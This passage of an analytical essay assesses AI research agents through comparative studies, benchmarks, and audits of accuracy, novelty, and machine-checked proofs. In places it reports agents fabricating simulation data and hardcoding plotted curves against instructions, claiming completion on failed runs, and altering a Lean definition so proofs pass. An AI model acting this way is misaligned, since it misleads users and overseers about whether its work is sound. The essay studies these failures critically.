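To check whether OpenClaw was to blame, the team repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's framework. This agent found a real dataset, which was an improvement, but it used up its $3,000 in just over two days, had little left for the larger experiments it needed, and again produced no new method. Kirgis and colleagues don't give a score from the original authors for this run, so the verdict is their own.

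### How much two rejections can show

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Africa added a side comment, marked as unsuitable for a real review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". A reviewer who hadn't worked on the question might not have held that against it. Several of the graders are also co-authors of the evaluation, and its core team discloses that some members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. But the agent's reviewing tool, which had no competing paper of its own, also recommended rejection, and both papers were over the page limit, which would have disqualified them anyway.

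Kirgis and colleagues also don't report how the two human papers, which they describe as high-quality, would score on the same form. NeurIPS has twice sent the same submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Such disagreement is unlikely to explain a score as low as 1 or 2, though it would matter a lot for a paper close to the threshold.

The human teams spent months on their papers, much longer than the agent had, and used far more computing, although the agent received only one question from each paper. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agent, because it left so much of its budget unused. A fairer reading is that six days of this agent's work were worth less than the human teams' months of work. It is impossible to tell how much less, because nobody graded what the teams had after their first week.

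Two projects are also a very small sample. An agent that succeeded on 78% of such projects would still fail both about 5% of the time, assuming the outcomes were independent, so two failures can't rule out a success rate of up to 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. The logs are more informative than the score here, because the same mistakes appeared in every run, including two pilot runs.

The result is also specific to the models of mid-2026. Anthropic had deliberately limited its stronger model, Fable 5, on frontier AI research, so the team couldn't test it. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators made predictions, and their median estimate was a 30% chance that the original authors would rate a paper at least a weak accept. They were too pessimistic about the engineering, with nine of eleven expecting the agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it couldn't fix.

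### ScientistTwo and 107 published papers

In September 2026, Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google reported nearly the opposite result in *ScientistTwo*. Their agent starts from a published machine learning paper and its code, looks for the method's weaknesses, and tries to beat it. They tested it on 107 papers accepted at leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML). It beat the published method on 86 of them, or 80%, and wrote a new paper for each.

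The average gain was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few very large gains pull up the average. On the four ICLR papers where it succeeded, the median was 2.2%. These figures leave out the 21 failures. Counting each failure as a gain of zero lowers the average to about 20%.

A run on the NeurIPS problems took two and a half days and cost $3,765 on average. If failed runs cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $4,700, which would still be cheap compared with a salary.

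Nine experienced human reviewers scored 33 of the papers and compared them with accepted human-written papers on a scale where 3.0 meant equal quality. The overall score was 3.0. Reviewers slightly preferred the human papers for their methods (2.9) and the AI papers for their choice of baselines and benchmarks (3.5). This is much better than two rejections, and it comes from a larger sample.

But all 33 papers came from successful runs. ScientistTwo had attempted 38 NeurIPS problems, and if reviewers had given the five failures the lowest score of 1, the average would have been about 2.7. Nam and colleagues don't say in the main text whether the reviewers knew which papers were AI-written. Nor do they report how long people would have taken to make the same improvements, so the result can't support a figure in months. Such a figure should be based on how long another laboratory would need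 to beat the method, starting from the same published code. The time the original authors spent isn't comparable, because they also produced the problem, the code and the result to beat.

Nam and colleagues also rely heavily on AI reviewers, which are less convincing. ScientistTwo revises its drafts using feedback from one called ScholarPeer. On the ICML problems, two rounds of revision raised the average ScholarPeer rating from 5.2 to 7.6 out of 10. The rating from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which was not used in the revisions, rose only from 5.6 to 5.7, so most of the improvement was specific to ScholarPeer. The Stanford tool would have accepted 72% of ScientistTwo's papers and 76% of the human NeurIPS papers. However, it was the most lenient reviewer in the six-day study, where it recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected.

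### Why a supplied score makes a problem easier

The difference between the two results probably has more to do with what the agents received at the start than with their models or budgets. ScientistTwo also used Claude Opus 4.8 for its coding, together with Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, and the budgets were similar.

ScientistTwo's problems come with datasets, working code, a measure of success and a record to beat. An agent can try an idea, read the score, and decide whether to keep the idea within hours. Suppose it generates 100 ideas, and each has an independent 3% chance of beating the record. There is a 95% chance that at least one will beat it, and the agent can use the scores to identify which. Without a score, the agent has to pick one idea on its own judgement. If its judgement is no better than chance, it succeeds 3% of the time.

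In the six-day study, nobody supplied such a score. The agent had to decide which data would make a fair test, how strong the evidence had to be, and whether a failed experiment meant the idea was bad or the experiment was. It got these decisions wrong. METR's staff had a similar complaint about the evaluations that models designed for its judgement tasks.

Choosing ideas by their scores also inflates the apparent gain. ScientistTwo picks its best idea using results on the full benchmark, then reports results from that same benchmark. If 20 ideas were all exactly as good as the published method, and each measured result varied randomly with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of the 20 would appear to beat the method by about 3.7%, since the highest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. Many benchmarks vary less than this. Luck of this size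 could explain a gain of 2.2%, but not one of 25%. Testing the chosen method once on data that the agent has never used would show whether the gain is real.

Another possible explanation is the software around the model, often called a scaffold, which manages its tools, memory and instructions. ScientistTwo's scaffold forces the agent to keep bringing in untried ideas, drop an idea after a fixed number of failed repairs, and answer reviewers with new experiments, all of which the agent in OpenClaw failed to do. Of the twelve collaborators whom Kirgis and colleagues surveyed, three thought that a stronger scaffold could fix a failure of this kind, and eight said "maybe". Running ScientistTwo on the trait and alarm questions would help separate the two explanations.

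Results from theoretical research suggest that a reliable check matters, whether or not it is a numerical score. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, gave groups of agents a statement of scope, papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira have found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, and a computer has verified some of the proofs. They estimate that a full review would take them months. This is evidence that agents can make progress on open problems, but because no human team worked on the same problems, it does not show how many months of human work that progress is worth.

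For a user, a win on supplied benchmarks is good evidence about some kinds of project and weak evidence about others. A laboratory that wants a faster algorithm for a well-defined problem is in much the same position as ScientistTwo. A hospital that wants to know what its kidney data could reveal has no score to guide a search, so its situation is closer to that of the six-day study.

### Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work

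Most research jobs contain both kinds of work. Epoch AI has tested models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research, running pilot experiments, analysing data and designing graphics. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about equal on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results.

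The percentages come from staff marking the work by hand against a list of requirements for each task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that 100% means a model could take over the task, and that anything less means they would reject the work or send it back. They also warn that 65% doesn't mean a model is 65% of the way to automation, because it may have met the easier requirements.

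A model can have a high average score and still fail every task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 60%. A fairly small improvement in the average score could therefore take a model from failing most such tasks to completing most of them.

One error from the October round resembles those in the six-day study. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Its report was well written but wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about the models. In general, models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding, than on work that required them to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples.

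No model met the standard on any task partly because of how Epoch AI maintains the test. Before the October results, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. If Epoch AI keeps removing tasks that models can do, its results will always show models failing the rest. The October round had only 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so removing one affects the results.

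The scores are also rising fast. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the best average, 65%. Fable 5.2 reached 82% less than a month later, which is a large improvement unless the tasks or the grading became easier. The test doesn't measure how long people take to do the tasks or to repair a model's work. It can show that a model isn't ready to work unsupervised, but an output that meets 82% of the requirements might still save an employee most of a day.

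In the 2024 benchmark RE-Bench, agents beat experts at machine learning problems on short time budgets but not on long ones. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that in PaperBench, a 2025 test of reproducing AI papers, the best agent scored 27%, compared with 41% for people.

### A fair contest

None of these comparisons measures both a human team and an agent from the same starting point. A research funder could organise one that does. The funder would first collect questions from laboratories that are about to start work on them and are willing to wait. For each question, both sides would receive the same data, code and papers. The organisers would also set aside some data that neither side sees until the end.

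The human participants would be researchers from the relevant field, randomly assigned to questions. They should be allowed to use ordinary AI tools, because METR's experience suggests that many good people would otherwise refuse to take part. The contest would then compare an autonomous agent with people who have AI assistance, which is also the choice most laboratories face. The organisers would log every hour that people spend preparing, restarting or correcting the agent.

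Equal treatment is harder to define for budgets. The six-day study gave its agent $3,000 for model use. At the $150 an hour that METR paid its software developers, that would buy 20 hours of human work. Few people could write a conference paper in that time, so the agent might win easily with equal money. It might also win with equal calendar time, because a person works perhaps 50 hours in six days and an agent can work for 144. If each side takes as long as it likes, the people have the advantage. The organisers should therefore state the money, computing, calendar time and number of runs in advance, and shouldn't call any of these choices neutral.

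The people running the comparison can avoid relying on a single time limit by collecting the human team's work at several points, for example after 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320 hours. Reviewers would then compare the agent's final report with each version. If they prefer it to the team's report at 80 hours but not to the one at 160, the run was worth between 80 and 160 hours of the team's work, which is a measurement of human-equivalent time rather than an estimate.

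METR has used the same idea on a smaller scale. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached after eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The script's running time was the score, so no one had to judge quality, whereas an open problem would need reviewers at each checkpoint.

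The reviewers should come from neither side and shouldn't know who wrote which report. AI writing can be recognisable even without names, so an editor could put all the reports into the same format and simplify the prose. The organisers could also ask reviewers to guess each report's origin. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. At least two reviewers should read each report, since the NeurIPS committees disagreed so often.

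Both sides should receive the same amount of feedback during the project. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), researchers developed a proof while an agent on Claude Opus 4.6 worked separately on the same problem, which is close to the design needed here. But experts reviewed the agent's drafts and sent it comments, as in peer review, so its final version also depended on their work. If a contest allows this, the human team should get the same reviews, and the reviewers' hours should count toward the resources the agent used.

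Finally, the comparison should count every run, including those that crash or end in a rejected paper. Agents and researchers should both be free to report that they found nothing. The agents in the six-day study had to submit a paper, and Kirgis and colleagues think this requirement may have led one agent to write up a negative result.

### How many projects a contest needs

A ratio of working times, like METR's task lengths, is easiest to analyse on a logarithmic scale. For each project, let H be the hours people need to reach an agreed standard and A the hours the agent needs. The organisers calculate ln(H/A) for each project, take the average, and convert it back into a ratio. With n independent projects and a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval extends from the average by about

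1.96 × s / √n

in each direction. To fix the ratio within a factor of 1.5, this has to be no more than ln 1.5, or 0.405. If s is 0.8, then n = (1.96 × 0.8 / 0.405)², which is about 15. An estimate that the agent is ten times as fast would then have an interval from about 6.7 to 15 times.

A standard deviation of 0.8 is close to the 0.86 implied by METR's timed attempts. It is reasonable if nearly all the variation comes from the people. If the agent's times vary just as much and independently, s rises to 0.8 × √2, or 1.13, and the contest needs twice as many projects. If the agent is also much better at some projects than others, s could be higher still:

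| Standard deviation of ln(H/A) | Within a factor of 2 | Within a factor of 1.5 | Within a factor of 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 projects | 15 | 50 |
| 1.13 | 11 | 30 | 99 |
| 1.5 | 18 | 53 | 174 |

The organisers would have to estimate s from the same few projects, so they should add two or three to each number. The projects must also be independent. Fifteen runs on one question would measure how the agent does on that question, and fifteen questions from one laboratory might all suit the agent for the same reason.

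Fifteen human teams working 320 hours each would cost $720,000 at METR's rate, while fifteen runs at ScientistTwo's average cost would come to about $56,000. The expense of the human teams is probably why nobody has held such a contest. But the total would be small for a company that sells research agents, and an estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.5 would be far more precise than any current one.

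Failures make the calculation harder, because an agent that never reaches the standard has no finishing time. Suppose the agent succeeds on six of the 15 projects, and on those it is 20 times as fast as people. Leaving out the other nine would produce the headline "20 times faster" for an agent that fails on most projects. The organisers should report both the 40% success rate and the ratio of 20 when it succeeds. With so few successes, both numbers would be imprecise. The 95% interval for the success rate runs from 16% to 68%, and the ratio could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 46.

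## Checking whether the findings are correct

To reach the agreed standard in such a contest, a report has to be right, and a report can be clear, detailed and full of citations while its main finding is wrong. An audit can show how often this happens. A good one has six steps:

1. Split the reports into statements that someone can check one at a time.
2. Classify each statement by its source: an analysis of the data, the published literature, or an interpretation that combines several results.
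3. Choose a random sample, because checkers who choose for themselves may pick the statements that are striking or easy.
4. Hide the agent's code and citations. A checker who reads the agent's notebook first may follow its reasoning and repeat its mistakes.
5. Ask experts to redo the work by running their own analysis, searching the literature themselves, or judging whether an interpretation follows from the results.
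6. Report the accuracy of each type separately, along with the number of statements.

### The 102 statements from Kosmos

Edison's audit of Kosmos followed this procedure quite closely. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they call representative and asked expert scientists to mark each one as supported or refuted. They told the experts not to open the reports' links or use them as evidence. For data statements, the experts wrote their own analysis in Python. Their numbers didn't have to match the report's exactly, as long as they supported the statement's central idea.

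The paper gives the results as percentages. The counts below are inferences: whole numbers that fit all four percentages and add up to 102.

| Type of statement | Supported (inferred) | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% | 74–92% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% | 64–92% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% | 36–77% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% | 71–86% |

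These intervals assume the statements are independent, which is optimistic because they all come from three reports. If statements in the same report tend even weakly to be right or wrong together (a correlation of 0.05), the 102 statements carry about as much information as 39 independent ones, and the overall interval widens to 64–89%.

The low score for interpretations is probably not due to chance. If interpretations were as accurate as data statements, a gap this large would appear only about 2% of the time. But the score is very uncertain. To estimate it to within ten percentage points, Edison would need about 94 interpretations, five times as many as it had.

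Interpretations matter most because the claimed discovery is usually one of them. In the brain-cooling run, the claims that some molecules rose and others fell are data statements. The claimed discovery is the interpretation that cooled brains save energy by recycling nucleotides. If that conclusion doesn't follow from the measurements, they are worth much less, even if they are correct.

The few expert answers that Mitchener and colleagues publish show different kinds of error. One refuted data statement reported a very strong correlation between a group of lipids and the molecule carnosine in mice that the researchers had kept warm. The expert found only a weak correlation that wasn't significant, and concluded that Kosmos had somehow mixed up the values for some of the mice, an error nobody could have spotted by reading the report.

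One refuted interpretation concerned the share of polyunsaturated fats in one type of membrane lipid, which was 31.0% in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. Kosmos presented the higher share as a way of adapting to cold. The expert objected that the difference might be too small to have any effect, and that the untreated mice fell in between, at 30.6%. The numbers were correct, but Kosmos drew too strong a conclusion from them. Evaluators also told Edison that Kosmos tends to make excessively strong claims.

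Two details of the procedure may make the reports look more accurate than a user would find them. First, the experts had to assume that the context for each interpretation was correct, so the 57.9% is the share of interpretations that follow reasonably from their premises, and some of those premises will be wrong. Second, when an expert answered "unsure" because a statement was unclear, Edison reworded it or supplied more information and asked the expert to decide. A user reading a report alone doesn't get these clarifications.

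### What 79.4% means for a whole report

At 79.4% accuracy, about five of the 25 claims in a typical Kosmos narrative are wrong, and a full report contains 15 to 21 errors. If errors were independent, the chance that all 25 claims in a narrative are correct would be 0.794²⁵, or about 0.3%.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, though. If an agent mixes up the values for several mice, every later statement that uses those values may be wrong, while a narrative based on a correct analysis may have no errors. Suppose half of all narratives contain ten errors and the other half contain none. The average is still five, but the chance of a flawless narrative is now 50%.

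Some errors are also harmless, such as a wrong p-value for a molecule that plays no part in the narrative's conclusion.

Someone deciding whether to act on a report needs to know how likely its main conclusion is to be sound more than how many errors it contains. Suppose that conclusion is an interpretation based on two data statements and one statement from the literature. If the errors are independent, the chance that all three premises are right and the conclusion follows is 0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579, or 35%. If the premises tend to be right or wrong together, the chance could be as high as 48%. Both figures assume that main conclusions are about as reliable as other interpretations, which nobody has tested. A conclusion can also be true even if the argument for it is bad.

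Edison checked some of its published discoveries with less effort by giving its data analysis agent the same dataset and asking it to test the claim. For the findings on tau and on ageing neurons, all five repeat runs agreed with Kosmos. This is good evidence that the calculation is repeatable, but weaker evidence that the finding is correct, because Edison had told the agent which claim to test and five copies of one agent probably make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study in which nine AI judges made the same mistakes so often that the panel was worth about two independent votes. Edison also tested the ageing result on mouse data from another research group, which is much more convincing than a sixth run on the original data. The effect was smaller in the mouse data but still present.

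### Testing a finding against chance

An expert who reproduces a correlation has shown that the agent calculated it correctly. The correlation could still be due to chance, especially if the agent looked at many correlations.

In the Kosmos run on type 2 diabetes, for example, the data listed 12 proteins that might bind differently to DNA because of a protective genetic variant. Kosmos searched several databases to test whether any of them regulate a group of five nearby genes. It found one significant match, ATF3 (p = 0.042), and included it in its proposed mechanism. If none of the 12 proteins were connected to the genes, and each got one independent test at the 5% level, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant match. Edison's follow-up with other datasets supported a role for one of the genes, but Mitchener and colleagues report no such support for ATF3.

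A null model addresses this problem by simulating what the same analysis would find by chance. Nusrat and Nusrat (2025), in *When AI Does Science*, used null models to audit three hypotheses that Kosmos had generated from public datasets in radiation biology. One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA repair and damage-response genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells respond through p53, a protein that coordinates the reaction to DNA damage. The test worked as follows:

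1. For each of four human cell lines, average the activity of the five genes before irradiation.
2. For each line, average the increase in nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after irradiation.
3. Rank the four lines on both measures and calculate the rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders match and −1 if they are opposite. The result was −0.40.
4. Pick five genes at random from the same dataset and calculate the correlation again. Repeat this 10,000 times.
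5. Count how many random sets have a correlation at least as far from zero as −0.40. The answer was 75.6%.

Three-quarters of arbitrary gene sets did at least as well as the ones Kosmos chose, and the correlation wasn't in the expected direction. Nusrat and Nusrat classify the hypothesis as false.

"Unsupported" would be more accurate. Four cell lines can have only 24 different orders, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other, almost exactly the share in the simulation. Even a perfect correlation would occur by chance in 2 of the 24 orders, or 8% of the time, so a two-sided test at the usual 5% level could hardly have confirmed the hypothesis, whatever the data. Four cell lines are also too few to refute it. Kosmos's real mistake was to present a pattern in so few cell lines as a discovery.

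The second hypothesis did better. Kosmos had proposed that two genes, OGT and CDO1, predict how strongly certain groups of genes respond to radiation in 16 breast cancer cell lines. The correlation for CDO1 was 0.70, and only 0.39% of 10,000 random genes did as well. The correlation for OGT was 0.23, and 34.1% of random genes did as well. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as the audit's one well-supported discovery. Their final tally is one success, one uncertain result and one failure, but it leaves out OGT, which would be a second failure.

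Even the CDO1 result is hard to interpret without knowing how Kosmos found the gene. If the dataset covers 20,000 genes, 0.39% is 78 genes, so dozens of others would correlate just as strongly. An agent that searched them all and reported a strong one would pass this test every time. The result means more if Kosmos picked CDO1 partly based on the literature on metabolism and stress, as Nusrat and Nusrat suggest. A test on new cell lines would show whether the correlation holds beyond this dataset.

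The uncertain result was a set of 12 genes meant to predict whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy and hormone treatment. In 248 patients, a higher score went with more than twice the risk of recurrence, but 37% of random 12-gene sets had an effect at least as large, possibly because many genes track how fast a tumour's cells divide. The result is therefore weaker evidence than most readers would infer from its conventional p-value of 0.007.

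The signature looked better on a second measure, the concordance index, which is the share of comparable pairs of patients in which the one with the higher score relapses first. The 12 genes scored 0.613, only a modest improvement on the 0.5 expected from guessing, but just 1.7% of random sets matched it. This may be the fairer comparison, because the size of the risk effect depends on how much the score varies between patients, and Nusrat and Nusrat don't mention putting the random scores on a common scale.

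Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that their null models are simple. Picking genes at random treats them as interchangeable, although the expression of genes in the same pathway rises and falls together. They also tested the hypotheses on the same data Kosmos used to generate them. Three hypotheses from one field are too few to establish an accuracy rate, since one success in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The audit is more useful for showing that a few simple simulations can distinguish a promising lead from noise that has a plausible biological explanation.

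### Newer agents on complete pieces of research

Both audits concern the November 2025 version of Kosmos. Errors in earlier agents' work were much easier to see. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested an early agent running on GPT-4o. Coding errors stopped five of its 12 experiments, several of its papers contained invented results, and some of its text was still placeholder wording such as "Conclusions Here".

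By early 2026, agents' code usually ran, but it often gave the wrong answer. In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the calculations in 30 published physics papers. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 78% for understanding the method but 21% for the accuracy of its data. No agent reproduced any paper correctly from start to finish. In one task, the agent left out a step that centres a light pulse in time, so the pulse moved outside the range of the output and the intensities came out as almost zero. The program raised no error, so the agent had no obvious reason to look for a mistake.

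In some tasks, agents also made up data. When a simulation crashed or ran too slowly, they filled the output files with values from simple formulas, even though the instructions explicitly forbade this. In one case, the agent wrote what looked like a complete simulation, but the scripts that drew the figures bypassed it and plotted curves with decay rates typed in by hand. Qiu and colleagues could detect this because they had correct results to compare with, but a scientist with a new question has none and would have to read the code.

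Later models do better, but most attempts at complete projects still fail. In October 2026, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra earned 59% of the available credit for reproducing papers from a range of disciplines, and passed 90% on 13 of the 93 papers. Claude Fable 5.1 earned 58% and passed 90% on 12. In November, *FrontierPhysics* (2026) reported results for 22 models on 56 tasks that 42 physicists had based on their own research. No model passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. A manual review of the agents' logs found that the main problems were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and a lack of expert intuition, rather than gaps in knowledge or failures to carry out the work. This fits the Kosmos audit, in which data statements were judged accurate much more often than interpretations.

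*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 97 tasks, mostly in chemistry, materials science and biology. Each task came with fixed data and a list of required files, so the agents didn't have to choose a question or plan the deliverables. The best agents, using GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, still completed only 20 tasks each in August 2026.

| Test | Published | Best model | Partial credit | Fully correct |
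|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | March 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 34% | 0 of 30 |
| Su and colleagues | August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 20 of 97 |
| *PAPERBENCHX* | October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 59% | 13 of 93 |

The tasks and pass marks differ, so the table doesn't show a trend. As in Epoch AI's tests, agents can have a high average score without fully completing any task. In Su and colleagues' electrochemistry and environmental tasks, the highest average was 95%, but no agent completed any of them, partly because the pass mark is 99.9 out of 100. A missing label on a figure could presumably fail a task whose science was sound, so the failure rates are higher than the rates of wrong findings.

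Measuring a trend requires running the same test on several models. Gusev and Bernal Neira give the example of Terminal-Bench Science, which has 70 tasks from real research workflows. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22%, while the newer Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 53% and 65%. Accuracy figures for agents, including the 79.4% for Kosmos, therefore go out of date within months.

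### Failed runs that end with a claim of success

An agent may report that its work is done even when the run has failed. Su and colleagues searched the final messages of 970 runs, by ten models using Claude Code, for words indicating that the work was done. Such words appeared in 641 (75.5%) of the 849 runs that failed and in 90.1% of the 121 that passed.

A message claiming completion is weak evidence that the run passed. About 109 successful runs and 641 failed ones claimed completion, so a run that made the claim had a 14.5% chance of having passed, compared with 12.5% for all runs.

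Many of the failed runs missed only one or two requirements, so their final messages were nearly true. But 61% of the runs that scored below 50 out of 100 also claimed completion. These claims aren't evidence of deliberate deception, since a model that fails to detect a mistake will naturally report that it has finished, but the user gets a false report either way.

A log without tool errors isn't reassuring either, since 94% of the successful runs had at least one, compared with 81% of the failed runs. This may be because agents that test their work run into more errors and then fix them.

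### Errors that automated reviewers miss

Checking a report by hand is slow, so developers often have another AI system do it. Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of review in *MLReplicate*. They submitted 37 papers by six research agents to an automated conference review, which accepted ten. Human experts then reviewed those ten, and 59% of their reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, which may have made them stricter. The agents also ran mostly on older models such as GPT-4o and o3-mini, so the 59% is probably too high for current agents. The result is still a reason not to rely on automated acceptance.

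More recent work suggests that invented numbers are becoming a smaller part of the problem. *Beyond fabrication* (October 2026) examined numerical claims in agent-written papers and found 53 that the evidence didn't support. In 47, the number was real but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. Only six numbers were missing from the agent's files altogether. A program that only searched the files for each number would have missed the 47 misattributed ones.

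In November, *ScientistCrew* (2026) reported a manual audit of five finished papers. The numbers were almost always right. The remaining errors were claims about a broader class of methods or situations than the study had tested. For example, one sentence described how wrong training labels affect linear classifiers, but the evidence covered only logistic regression, which is one type. The system's automated auditor marked the sentence as supported because it found a related claim in its list. Five papers are a small sample, but Kosmos's weakest statements also claimed more than the evidence covered. Fixing this error usually takes someone who knows the field.

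An auditor can also be too quick to assume that a claim is wrong. A missing file is a reason to look further. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an attempt to trace the claims of several AI research systems back to their evidence. The first pass left 42% to 59% of the examined claims unverified for every system except the paper's own, where it left 7%. Reviewers then looked at 172 of these unresolved cases with access to more evidence. They found support for 113, or about two-thirds, decided that 34 had drifted from the evidence, and couldn't settle 25.

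Automated checks are still worth running. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a test in which automated verifiers with access to the logs caught nearly all the failed computations that researchers had planted. The verifiers were worse at spotting disagreements between a paper and its code. A sensible audit would use software to find failed computations and reserve the experts' time for checking interpretations.

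### What a machine-checked proof settles

Mathematics has a much stronger test. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a proof is written as code, and a small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If a proof passes and uses no unproved assumptions, it is correct unless the checker has a bug. Readers don't have to trust the model that wrote it, or even follow the argument.

Agents can still get around the check. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe an audit that rejected 19 of 44 apparently successful proofs because they contained a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. The placeholder is easy to catch because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. A group of research agents found a less visible shortcut. They changed a definition, which led Lean to accept 34 of their 71 tasks. The list of assumptions doesn't reveal this, because the proof is valid and only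 the meaning of the theorem has changed.

A reader therefore has to check whether the formal statement is the one the author meant to prove. Lean would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, which is true only because there are no such numbers. A formal proof about the behaviour of gases and plasmas had a similar flaw. One of its conditions referred to a class of functions that turned out to contain only the zero function, so the statement held trivially. Lean accepted the proof, and a human reviewer found the mistake.

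Even a meaningful theorem may not prove what people think it does. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time, and a Lean check followed within 17 hours. The theorem is about a fluid acted on by an outside force, but most people who mention the Navier–Stokes problem mean the version without such a force, which this proof doesn't address.

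Comparing a statement with its intended meaning takes far less work than checking its proof, which in this case came with a 166-page report. Both people and agents can make the comparison. Gusev and Bernal Neira suggest rechecking a random sample to see how often each is wrong.

Little of this helps check findings like those Kosmos produces. A proof assistant can confirm that a statistical formula follows from its assumptions, but it can't check whether an agent has mixed up the mice or whether a one-point difference in their lipids matters.

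## Checking whether the hypotheses are new

A correct finding may have been in the literature for years, and a scientist could look it up instead of working it out again. If an agent spends a night reaching a conclusion that is already in a 2019 paper, the human-equivalent time is the length of a literature search, perhaps two days, even if the original study took years.

### Five kinds of newness

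Developers use the word "novel" for several different things. Suppose an agent reports that a particular protein rises before a patient's kidneys fail. There are five ways in which this could be new:

- The agent's builders had never heard of it, although a kidney specialist may have.
- Nobody has published it, although another team may have the same result in a draft.
- Earlier work suggested that the protein matters, and the agent has found new evidence for this known idea.
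- The agent has applied a known method in a setting where nobody had tried it.
- Nobody has proposed the idea before.

A finding can be new in more than one of these ways, and each justifies a different amount of credit. The full working time counts if the result is only in another team's draft, because no search would have found it, but almost none of that time counts if the finding is new only to the builders.

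### Four Kosmos findings

Mitchener and colleagues describe four of their seven discoveries as novel contributions to the literature. They differ a good deal:

| Finding | What people already knew | Main kind of newness |
|---|---|---|
| The protein SOD2 may reduce scarring of the heart muscle | SOD2 levels correlate with scarring | New evidence for a known idea |
| A genetic variant may protect against type 2 diabetes through the gene SSR1 | The variant goes with lower risk, and SSR1 affects insulin | New evidence for a known idea |
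| Proteins from the scaffolding around neurons start to decline faster at a certain point as tau builds up | The proteins decline, and the statistical method is common | Known method in a new setting |
| Some ageing neurons may lose the enzymes that hide an "eat me" signal | The signal exists, and the enzymes help to hide it | New idea |

The SOD2 result is the least new. It comes from Mendelian randomisation, which uses inherited genetic variants as a natural experiment to test whether a protein affects a disease. Researchers chose this method, told Kosmos which software to use, and ran the same analysis themselves for a paper they hadn't yet published. Of the 32 proteins that passed the significance threshold, 31 were the same in both analyses. Kosmos also suggested that SOD2 in the bloodstream protects the heart through its effect on blood vessels. That idea would be new, but laboratory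 tests were still under way when the Kosmos paper appeared.

For the diabetes finding, the researchers cited a public dataset that already predicted that the DNA around the variant regulates SSR1. That prediction makes the hypothesis more likely to be true but less likely to be new. The newest part is the proposed chain of events through the protein ATF3, which has little statistical support.

In the tau run, Kosmos fitted a line with a break in it to find when the decline speeds up. Mitchener and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, nobody had used this approach to study molecular events along a cellular timeline. But Bacher and colleagues describe a close precedent in *Trendy* (2018), software that fits such lines to gene activity in ordered samples and reports where the breaks fall. Using the method on protein levels in neurons ordered by tau may still be new, but the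 claim in the Kosmos paper's heading that Kosmos "independently develops new methods" is too strong.

The ageing result comes closest to a new idea. Kosmos found that in neurons of the entorhinal cortex, one of the first places where tau builds up, the genes for enzymes called flippases become less active with age. Flippases keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. If the molecule appears on the outside, it signals immune cells to eat the cell. Kosmos proposed that this is why these neurons are so vulnerable. The researchers who made the dataset had not noticed this possible explanation. Like the co-scientist's hypothesis about bacterial DNA, it combines pieces that were already published, but so do many good hypotheses by people.

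The academic groups that worked with Edison rated the novelty of the valuable findings from cycle 20 as moderate to complete. They knew their subfields well and would probably have noticed if someone had already published a very similar finding. But they rated the novelty only of findings they had already judged valuable, and even a specialist can miss an idea published under another name in a neighbouring field.

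### How to check for prior art

Prior art is earlier work that already contains an idea or result presented as new. A check for it takes five steps, which the flippase hypothesis can illustrate:

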